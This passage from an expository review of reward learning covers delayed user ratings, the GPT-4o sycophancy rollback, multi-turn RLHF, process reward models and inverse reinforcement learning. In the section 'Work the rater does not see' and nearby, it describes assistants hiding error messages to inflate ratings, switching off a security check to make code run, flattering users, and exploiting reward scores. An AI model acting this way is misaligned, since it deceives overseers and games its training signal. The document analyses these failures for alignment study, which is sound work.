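Waiting for real consequences is possible on a small scale. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them again when they open an email that seems related. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

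The fall in trust was the only statistically significant change among five kinds of rating (p = 0.045). If the five tests were independent and nothing had changed, at least one would be significant about 23 per cent of the time. A related email also does not show that the person had acted on the advice.

Larger studies suggest that early enthusiasm lasts in some cases but not in others. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who set goals with a chatbot rated their likelihood of recommending it at 6.83 on average, compared with 5.47 for a questionnaire and 4.73 for a control task. Two weeks later, the three groups no longer differed reliably overall, though the chatbot group still did better than the control group. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a more lasting benefit from one session with a chatbot. Users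 rated it highly straight away, and a week later 56 per cent of those who replied still reported a sudden insight, compared with 23 per cent of the control group. An early rating can therefore be a good forecast, but a company has to ask again later to find out whether it was.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined effect of this and other changes was to weaken the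 main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable results. The user trials had the same weakness as the ratings, because both measured whether people liked the model over a short period.

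The case shows that a developer can ship a model with this fault and that the usual checks can miss it. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and published no experiment that separated their effects. Its explanation is therefore an informed judgment.

Later ratings might not have prevented the problem either, since someone who enjoys flattery today may still enjoy it next month. The harm may also occur outside the conversation. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), flattering chatbots affect how people experience their interactions with one another. One experiment in the paper randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. If a user later finds a friend's honest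 opinion tiresome, a thumbs-up given earlier to a chatbot's reply cannot reflect that.

### One turn or the whole conversation

A single turn is hard to judge even if nothing outside the conversation matters. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer well. Asking the user for details may be better than answering at once, but a rater can't know this without seeing how the user replies and how the chatbot uses the reply.

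The rater also has to guess how capable the chatbot is. A clarifying question helps only if the chatbot can use the answer. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which changing people's beliefs about a system's abilities changed their preferences. Raters who expect too much may favour an ambitious opening that the chatbot cannot follow up.

Shani and colleagues compared training on single turns with training on whole conversations. One language model played a teacher and another played a student, who might, for instance, learn best through discussion and get anxious during lectures. For single-turn training, a judge compared two possible replies at one point in the lesson, considering their likely effect on the rest of the lesson. For whole-conversation training, the judge compared two finished lessons. Both methods trained a reward model.

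The judge preferred the lessons from whole-conversation training 55 per cent of the time with a teacher of 770 million parameters and 82 per cent of the time with a teacher of 3 billion. Another method learned directly from preferences between whole conversations, without turning them into rewards. It beat single-turn training 72 per cent of the time with the smaller teacher and 95 per cent with the larger one.

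Shani and colleagues also tried continuing the lesson to its end from each of the two replies before the judge compared them. The judge then had no need to forecast, yet whole-conversation training with a reward model still won 59 per cent of the time. They suggest that the comparisons went out of date. Each comparison measured how well a reply works out if the teacher continues as it did before training, but training changes how the teacher continues. The COACH study found the same dependence in people's scores for an action, which changed with the learner's current behaviour.

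The judges and students were all language models, so these results show which method best satisfies a particular automated judge. Comparing whole lessons also does not measure what the student remembers a month later. Each judgment is less informative too, because a rater who prefers one ten-turn lesson to another does not indicate which turns made the difference.

Most developers still collect judgments about single replies. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that even when the data contain multi-turn conversations, raters normally compare only the replies to the final prompt. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes methods for training on whole conversations, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write that, as far as they know, training pipelines have not widely adopted preferences over several turns.

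### Reading the scores as advantages

If raters can judge only one turn at a time, it is surprising that chatbots trained on their judgments can hold a conversation. Knox and colleagues offer an explanation. The standard method treats the reward model's score as a reward and trains the language model to maximize the score of its current reply, as though the conversation ended there. This amounts to a discount factor of 0, which is an odd choice for a chatbot because each reply affects the rest of the conversation. But as with TAMER, the choice is correct if the scores already take the future into account, as advantages do.

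Suppose a user asks for help with a program but leaves out the error message. If the model guesses, the answer helps a little, the reward is 0.4, and the conversation ends. If the model asks for the message, the reward is 0 now and 1 on the next turn, when it gives a full solution. Without discounting, the total reward is 1 for asking and 0.4 for guessing, so their advantages are 0 and −0.6.

Training a model to maximize the rating of its next reply will teach it to ask for the message if raters consider where each reply leads, because they will then prefer the question to the guess. If raters count only immediate help, they will prefer the guess, and the model will never ask. The method therefore works only when raters conflate reward with value, although the same conflation spoils a reward function.

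Knox and colleagues point out that the code is identical under both readings, so existing chatbots need no retraining. The difference matters to a developer who wants to reuse the scores over several turns, perhaps so that the model can learn from how conversations turn out. As with the child's choices, comparisons determine only the gap between the scores, here 0.6. If the reward model happens to give the question a score of 2 and the guess a score of 1.4, a language model trained to maximize its total score over a conversation will be rewarded for asking more questions.

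The developer could instead fit a reward function assuming that raters judge by regret. Knox and colleagues consider this more consistent but difficult for large models, because the method has to re-estimate the best possible continuation every time the reward function changes during training.

This reading also assumes that raters forecast well. The evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery van task, where participants had learned the rules and could see the whole map. A customer who has wrongly been told that a television has 8K resolution will forecast badly, like the child who thinks the park is open, so the learner will infer the wrong advantage from the customer's rating.

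### Grading single steps of reasoning

Language models often solve a mathematical problem by writing a series of steps, and a developer may want to reward good steps as well as a correct final answer. A *process reward model* scores each step. To train one, the developer must decide what to ask about a step, and three natural questions have different answers. In the table, a model's chance of solving a problem is 60 per cent before it writes its next step.

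| Next step | Is it correct? | Will it lead to the answer? | Does it improve the chances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | Yes | 60% | No change |
| Finds a useful substitution | Yes | 90% | Up 30 points |
| Makes a slip that the model often catches later | No | 50% | Down 10 points |

If the only reward is 1 for a right answer, the value of the state after a step is the model's chance of reaching the right answer from there. The step's advantage over what the model would usually do next is how much the step changes that chance. A rater has to predict how the solution will continue to judge the value or the advantage, but not to judge whether the step is correct.

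Rewarding a model at each step with its chance of success counts the future repeatedly, as in the example of the child on the road. A model with a 60 per cent chance could restate the problem ten times and collect 10 × 0.6 = 6. Shaping, with the chance of success as the potential, avoids this by rewarding the changes in that chance instead. The changes from a 60 per cent chance to a right answer add up to 0.4, however many steps the model takes.

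Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used the first question in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People working for OpenAI labelled about 800,000 steps by whether they were correct and reasonable. A model trained on these labels scored each solution by the probability that all its steps were correct, so restating the problem could not raise the score. Given many attempts at each problem in a set of competition problems, the model picked a correct attempt for 78 per cent of the problems, compared with 72 per cent for a reward model trained only on final answers.

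Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaces them with estimates of how likely each step is to lead to a correct answer. A language model finishes the solution several times from each step, and the step's label is the share of those attempts that reach the correct answer. That share depends on the model, since a strong model may recover from a bad step and a weak model may fail after a good step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, found that these labels worked less well than judgments by people or another language model about whether the step was correct.

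Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for the third question. They score each step by how much it changes a separate model's chance of finishing the solution correctly, because a step that makes no difference to a strong model may still be progress. They report that searching for solutions with these scores was over 8 per cent more accurate than searching with a reward model for final answers. All of these results come from mathematics, where someone can eventually check the answer. A rater who forecasts whether a step in a legal argument or a business plan will lead to success has nothing to check the forecast against.

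### Work the rater does not see

A rater may also judge badly because they can't see part of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software while the user sees only a log. The assistant can suppress error messages, so an empty log could mean it hid a failure or never tried.

Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 2, a failure with an error message −1, a hidden failure −2 because it is harder to fix, and not trying 0. An honest attempt is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 on average, and an attempt that hides errors is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. But if the user thinks that a silent log conceals a failure only 10 per cent of the time, and otherwise means the assistant did not try, they will value a silent log at 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth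 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.9, so training on the user's ratings teaches the assistant to hide errors. In this example, hiding errors stops improving the average rating only if the user thinks that at least half of all silent logs conceal a failure.

If the user is distrustful, an assistant may instead fill the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues call the first fault *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that training will produce at least one of them if the log depends only on what happened and the behaviour that looks best to the rater is not the best behaviour.

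They also tried telling the learner what the rater believes. In four small simulated cases where ordinary training failed, this produced the best behaviour in three. In the fourth, a success got the same rating whether error messages were switched off or left on, so the learner could not tell which the user wanted. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the approach further, but a company would still need to know what its raters assume about events they did not see.

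Longer tasks make both problems worse. An assistant that works for a day may change hundreds of files and then write a summary. A rater who reads only the summary misses most of the work, as well as anything that breaks next month. Waiting will reveal that a program does not run, but it may not reveal that the assistant switched off a security check to make it run. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore train a second model to search the full record for deception, and they penalise the first model when a verifier confirms what the second one finds.

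### When a program can check the result

Developers can avoid ratings when a program can check the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. DeepSeek trained its R1 model in 2025 largely on such checks. Its report lists process reward models among the approaches that did not work out, because steps were hard to define and judge, and the model learned to exploit the scores.

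Testing work after it is finished is a strong answer to the problem of early judgment, and the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the work looks. But tests cover only what someone thought to check. Code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain, and a correct final answer doesn't show how the assistant reached it or whether it damaged anything on the way.

Much of what people ask language models to do has no such check. One task in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) is to plan the best first experiment for a research proposal, on a budget of $30,000 a month. The plan is useful if the experiment is informative, but the grader, a language model acting as an expert critic, judges the plan as written. Running a thousand such experiments for a month each could cost $30 million, and someone would still have to decide which results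 were useful.

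## Learning rewards from behaviour instead of answers

All the methods so far rely on the respondent's answers, whether numbers, choices between segments or ratings. Zhang and Parkes wanted to avoid this, so their learner watches what the respondent does, offers a payment for doing something else, and watches again. The respondent never has to separate reward from value, because he acts on the total and the learner infers the reward from his actions.

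### What a single policy shows

The method starts from a result in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), which describes every reward function that would make an observed policy optimal. Suppose the respondent takes action a in state s. If he plans perfectly, no other action b can lead to better states on average:

Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s,b,s′) V(s′)

The reward of s does not appear in the inequality because the agent collects it whichever action he takes. Once the learner knows the policy, it can use the Bellman equation to write each value as a weighted sum of rewards, with weights it can calculate, so the values add no unknowns. Each inequality is therefore linear in the rewards. A map with 20 states and 5 actions gives 80 inequalities, four per state.

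Suppose the park is open next to the road, and the parents know that the road has a reward of −1 and home a reward of 2, but not the park's reward, p. The child walks to the park and stays there, which is worth 10p, so the parents learn only that 10p ≥ 2, or p ≥ 0.2. They would see the same walk if p were 0.3 or 3, but a treat to bring him home would have to be worth more than 1 if p were 0.3 and more than 28 if p were 3.

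### Guessing, paying and watching

The child goes home only if 2 plus the payment is at least 10p. To learn more about p, the parents guess a reward that fits what they have seen, say 0.65. A child with that reward would need a payment of more than 4.5, so they offer 5 for coming home. He stays in the park, which shows that the guess was wrong and gives a new inequality, 10p ≥ 2 + 5, ruling out every value below 0.7. They then guess 1.05 and offer 9. He comes home, so 10p ≤ 2 + 9, and p lies between 0.7 and 1.1.

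Parents who only want him home can stop there. To pay less, they could offer 7, which he would refuse, and they would learn that p is at least 0.9. He might accept or refuse an offer of exactly 8, because the true p is 1, which would leave him indifferent. Zhang and Parkes therefore look for payments that make the desired behaviour better than any alternative by at least a small margin, ε.

If the parents do not know home's reward either, they can infer only that 10p exceeds it by between 5 and 9 from the same two responses. That is enough to choose a payment, but not to predict whether he would rather go home or to a friend's house.

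Zhang and Parkes point out that, with larger maps, each new policy adds a set of inequalities, whereas an answer to a question typically adds one. In the version they simulated, the parents have a limited budget and their own rewards for where the child goes, but no particular route in mind. The learner records the best result so far and considers only guesses under which a payment within the budget would improve on it. It stops when no such guess remains.

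Finding the best affordable policy is hard even when the learner knows the child's rewards. Zhang and Parkes prove that it is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, in which someone must choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. No known method solves every case of that problem quickly. If the parents name the policy they want, they can find the cheapest payments with a linear program, which is much easier to solve.

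### Seven rounds in a simulation

The simulated child walked home on maps of up to 16 states. The budget was usually enough to pay for a walk home with a stop at the park, but rarely enough for a walk home without a stop. The best of four methods for guessing the child's reward needed fewer than 7 rounds on average. It picked a guess well inside the set of remaining rewards and a payment that would work by some margin if the guess was right, so a refusal also ruled out many similar guesses. Solving for the payments took about 20 seconds with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes with 20 states.

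The related method, in which the parents name the policy, comes with a guarantee. The learner guesses the centroid, or centre of gravity, of the set of remaining rewards. Any straight cut through the centroid leaves at least 1/e of the set, about 37 per cent, on each side, so each failed guess removes at least that much. With n states, the number of rounds is at most

n × ln(Rmax/δ) / ln(1/(1 − 1/e)), where δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ)

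Rmax is the largest size a reward can have, and δ is the precision the learner needs. With 16 states and the settings of the simulated walk, the bound is about 260 rounds. It is logarithmic in the number of reward functions the learner may have to tell apart, but it is still too large to be practical with a real child. The method seems to be much faster in practice. Zhang and Parkes mention a simulation of an advertiser influencing the links on a website, in which the method took about 10 rounds with up to 100 states.

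None of these tests involved people. A round would take longer with a real child, because he needs time to settle into new habits and his parents have to see what he does in every state, including corners he normally never passes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, point out the same difficulty with one of Ng and Russell's methods. Zhang and Parkes suggest using samples of behaviour when the learner cannot observe the whole policy. If each round took two weeks, seven rounds would take more than three months, and the child's rewards would have to stay the same throughout.

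They preferred payments mainly because they considered questions intrusive. But rearranging a web page to see how visitors react can be more intrusive than a questionnaire, because visitors can't ignore the new layout. Visitors may also not realise that the site's owner is trying to learn something from them, as they would if they were answering a question.

### A child who holds out

Suppose the child had stayed in the park when his parents offered 9. They would conclude that p is at least 1.1, but he may have had another reason to refuse.

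A child who has noticed that every refusal leads to a larger offer may refuse 9 because he is waiting for 12. Zhang and Parkes assume that the respondent never reasons this way. They add in a footnote that a simple rule can still teach a strategic respondent the desired behaviour if he is patient enough and the budget allows it. Zhang and colleagues explain why this works when the child prefers any offer to none. He wants to influence the offers, but he also wants to keep his parents from giving up. The parents can therefore get the behaviour they want and still learn the wrong reward. If the child's p is 1 but he refuses 9 and accepts 12, they will infer that it is between 1.1 and 1.4.

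A cooperative respondent can mislead the learner too. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* says designers should expect people to depart from expert behaviour to communicate what they want. For example, a child who wants to show his parents how much he likes the park might go there even when he would rather be at home. A learner that expects such signals can use them, but one that assumes he is simply maximising his reward will overestimate p.

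### Payments for things without a price

The method also relies on the respondent adding payments to his own rewards. If the parents pay in money, they measure the park's value by the amount that would make him leave, which is a selling price. Selling prices can differ from buying prices, and people can refuse to trade at all, both when they act and when they answer questions. If someone turns down $60 to give up an evening with a friend, the learner can't tell whether the evening was worth more than $60 to them or the offer insulted them.

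A payment may also change the reward it is supposed to measure. In 1973 the psychologists Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who already liked drawing. Some drew after being promised a certificate. A week or two later, when no certificate was offered, these children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as the others. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found a similar effect with a penalty. When Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the fines ended. Psychologists have disagreed about how common such effects are, and rewards seem to do less harm when the activity was already dull.

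Suppose the offer makes coming home feel like a chore, so home's own reward falls from 2 to 0. The child now needs 10 instead of 8, so he refuses 9, and his parents again conclude that p is at least 1.1. They can't detect the mistake from his later behaviour, because a child who likes the park more would act the same way while the payments continue.

The learner could avoid payments by changing something else. Zhang and Parkes suggest altering the physical surroundings, for instance by putting a door in a wall, and show that the same cycle of guessing and watching still works, provided the set of states stays the same. Suppose the parents can make the route to the park longer while home remains one step away. If the park is n steps away, going there is worth

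0.9ⁿ × (10 + 10p) − 10

and going home is worth 0.8. If the child goes to the park when it is five steps away but goes home when it is six, p must be between about 0.83 and 1.03. This range is narrower than the one from the payments of 5 and 9, and nobody has put a price on the park. The parents have measured it against the child's dislike of walking instead. They still need to know the rewards of the road and home on that scale, and they have to be able to change the route.

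### Goals and errors of planning

All of these calculations assume that the child is good at getting what he wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what a learner can infer without that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the behaviour.

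Without assumptions about how an agent plans, even complete knowledge of its behaviour does not rule out any reward function. The child who walks to the park may like it and plan well. He may hate it and plan perfectly to get what he hates. He may also want nothing and walk there out of habit. Whatever policy the learner follows on his behalf, its loss under some possible reward function would be at least half the worst loss any policy could cause.

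When several explanations fit the same behaviour, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this preference does not help. A realistic account of the child has to include his rewards and his particular biases, which already determine his walk. An account that just lists the walk and says he wants nothing can be shorter. An account that reverses every reward and makes the planner seek the worst outcome is barely longer than the realistic one. The result depends somewhat on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is the shortest, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable language.

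The parents can use payments to rule out the child who hates the park and seeks what he hates, but only by assuming that children like treats. If he liked treats, he would never accept the 9, because a treat at home would give him another reason to stay away, but he would accept it if he disliked them. Watching him can't establish that he likes treats without some other assumption about how he plans. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They note that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people share many of these assumptions.

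The theorem's practical importance is easier to see with a more plausible explanation than that the child plans to be miserable. He might go to the park every day because he loves it, or because he means to go home but sees his friends on the swings and forgets. His parents should help him remember in the second case, but in the first a reminder would only annoy him.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assume that the respondent makes mistakes at random, and makes serious ones less often. Their learner estimates how consistent he is as well as what he wants. They report accurate results from imperfect behaviour, and their program found policies that served his preferences better than his own policy did. But a child who forgets at the same corner every day is making a systematic mistake. If his mistakes were random, he would sometimes remember, so the learner will infer that he likes the park.

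Asking the child helps here, because an answer like "I meant to go home" is short, needs no numbers and distinguishes two explanations that fit the same behaviour. Strictly, the theorem applies to speech too, because talking is part of behaviour and the learner has to assume that the child is telling the truth. But honesty is a much easier assumption to accept than perfect planning.

### A model that is slightly wrong

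Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate. They therefore ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward becomes misleading, and conclude that even very mild errors can have large effects.

The parents can infer the wrong reward if they assume the wrong discount factor. The child's discount factor is 0.9, and he starts going home when the payment reaches 8. If his parents think it is 0.95, they will calculate that staying in the park is worth 20p. Since 20p = 2 + 8, they will conclude that p is 0.5, half its true value.

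This mistake is harmless as long as nothing changes, because the two errors cancel and the parents still offer the right payment. Suppose the park starts closing ten steps after the child arrives, which ends the walk. Ten steps there are worth about 6.5 to him, so he needs a payment of about 4.5 to go home. His parents calculate that the visit is worth 4.0 and offer slightly more than 2, so he goes to the park.

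The second situation also lets them correct the mistake. If they raise the offer until he comes home, they will find that the shorter visit is worth about 65 per cent as much as staying forever. Since that share equals 1 − γ¹⁰, his discount factor must be about 0.9, and p must be 1.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They prove that when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward. But their proof uses a person who differs from the model at exactly the actions in the learner's data, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

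Their main result rules out such cases. Roughly, it requires that when a reward rises, an action that has become less attractive never becomes more attractive again. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × the error in the model

The model's error is how far its predictions differ from what the person does in the states they visit, and c depends on how sharply the behaviour distinguishes between rewards. Halving the model's error is enough to halve the bound on the squared error. Hong and colleagues report that small modelling errors did little harm in grid maps and in the game *Lunar Lander*, including with demonstrations by real people.

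The two papers may disagree partly because Hong and colleagues assume that correctly interpreted data would point to a single reward. They also acknowledge that the condition about preferences fails in some simple navigation problems. They note that some environments greatly amplify errors in the reward, so even a small error can do harm.

The learner's assumption about what kind of mistakes a person makes also matters. In *Human irrationality* (2021), simulated learners inferred rewards from several kinds of irrational behaviour. Assuming the wrong kind reduced their accuracy far more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away to notice. A learner that assumes far-sighted planning with random mistakes concludes that the distant reward cannot be much larger. When the learner knew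 the kind of irrationality, it sometimes learned more than it would have from a perfect planner.

### Several environments and kinds of feedback

The closing park helped because it gave the parents a second environment to learn from. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) study how a teacher should choose environments and kinds of feedback together. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features. If every route in an environment has the same amount of some feature, no amount of feedback there can reveal that feature's weight. For example, a child whose routes all cross exactly one busy street cannot show how much he minds crossing.

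They compare four kinds of feedback:

- a demonstration, which shows the best route from some starting point;
- a comparison between any two routes;
- a correction, which replaces a robot's route with a better one from the same start;
- an emergency stop, which shows that halting is better than carrying on.

With unlimited data, comparisons narrow down the reward more than any other kind of feedback, largely because of how Larian and colleagues model each kind. They treat a demonstration as a comparison between the best route and every alternative from the same start, and a correction or a stop as a comparison between two particular routes. Someone who can compare any two routes can therefore convey everything the other kinds do and more, such as which of two poor routes is worse, which a child who always takes the best route never shows. To prove that comparisons do strictly better, Larian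 and colleagues assume that at least one of these extra comparisons is informative.

The order changes when feedback is scarce. In tests on one small map with between 1 and 20 pieces of feedback, demonstrations always left the fewest rewards consistent with the feedback, though comparisons nearly caught up at 15 or more pieces. A single demonstration shows that the chosen action beats every other action in each state along the route, while a comparison gives only one inequality.

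Larian and colleagues then built a method that chooses the most informative maps, then chooses feedback within them. They generated 50 grid maps with the same true reward and kept 10 for testing. Whichever kind of feedback was used, a learner taught this way behaved perfectly on the test maps, while one given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did much worse. The results were similar in a second set of maps with pools of lava. In these maps, the learner learned more from randomly chosen emergency stops than from randomly chosen comparisons, because stops tended to come just before the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it.

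The simulated teacher never made mistakes and always compared routes by their total reward. People who judge a route by where it leads would compare routes differently. The teacher also knew the true reward and used it to choose what to show. A learner that does not yet know the reward cannot do this, but it can look for environments in which its remaining guesses predict different behaviour. For example, the parents who were unsure about the child's discount factor could have chosen the park's closing time so that different discount factors would lead to different behaviour.
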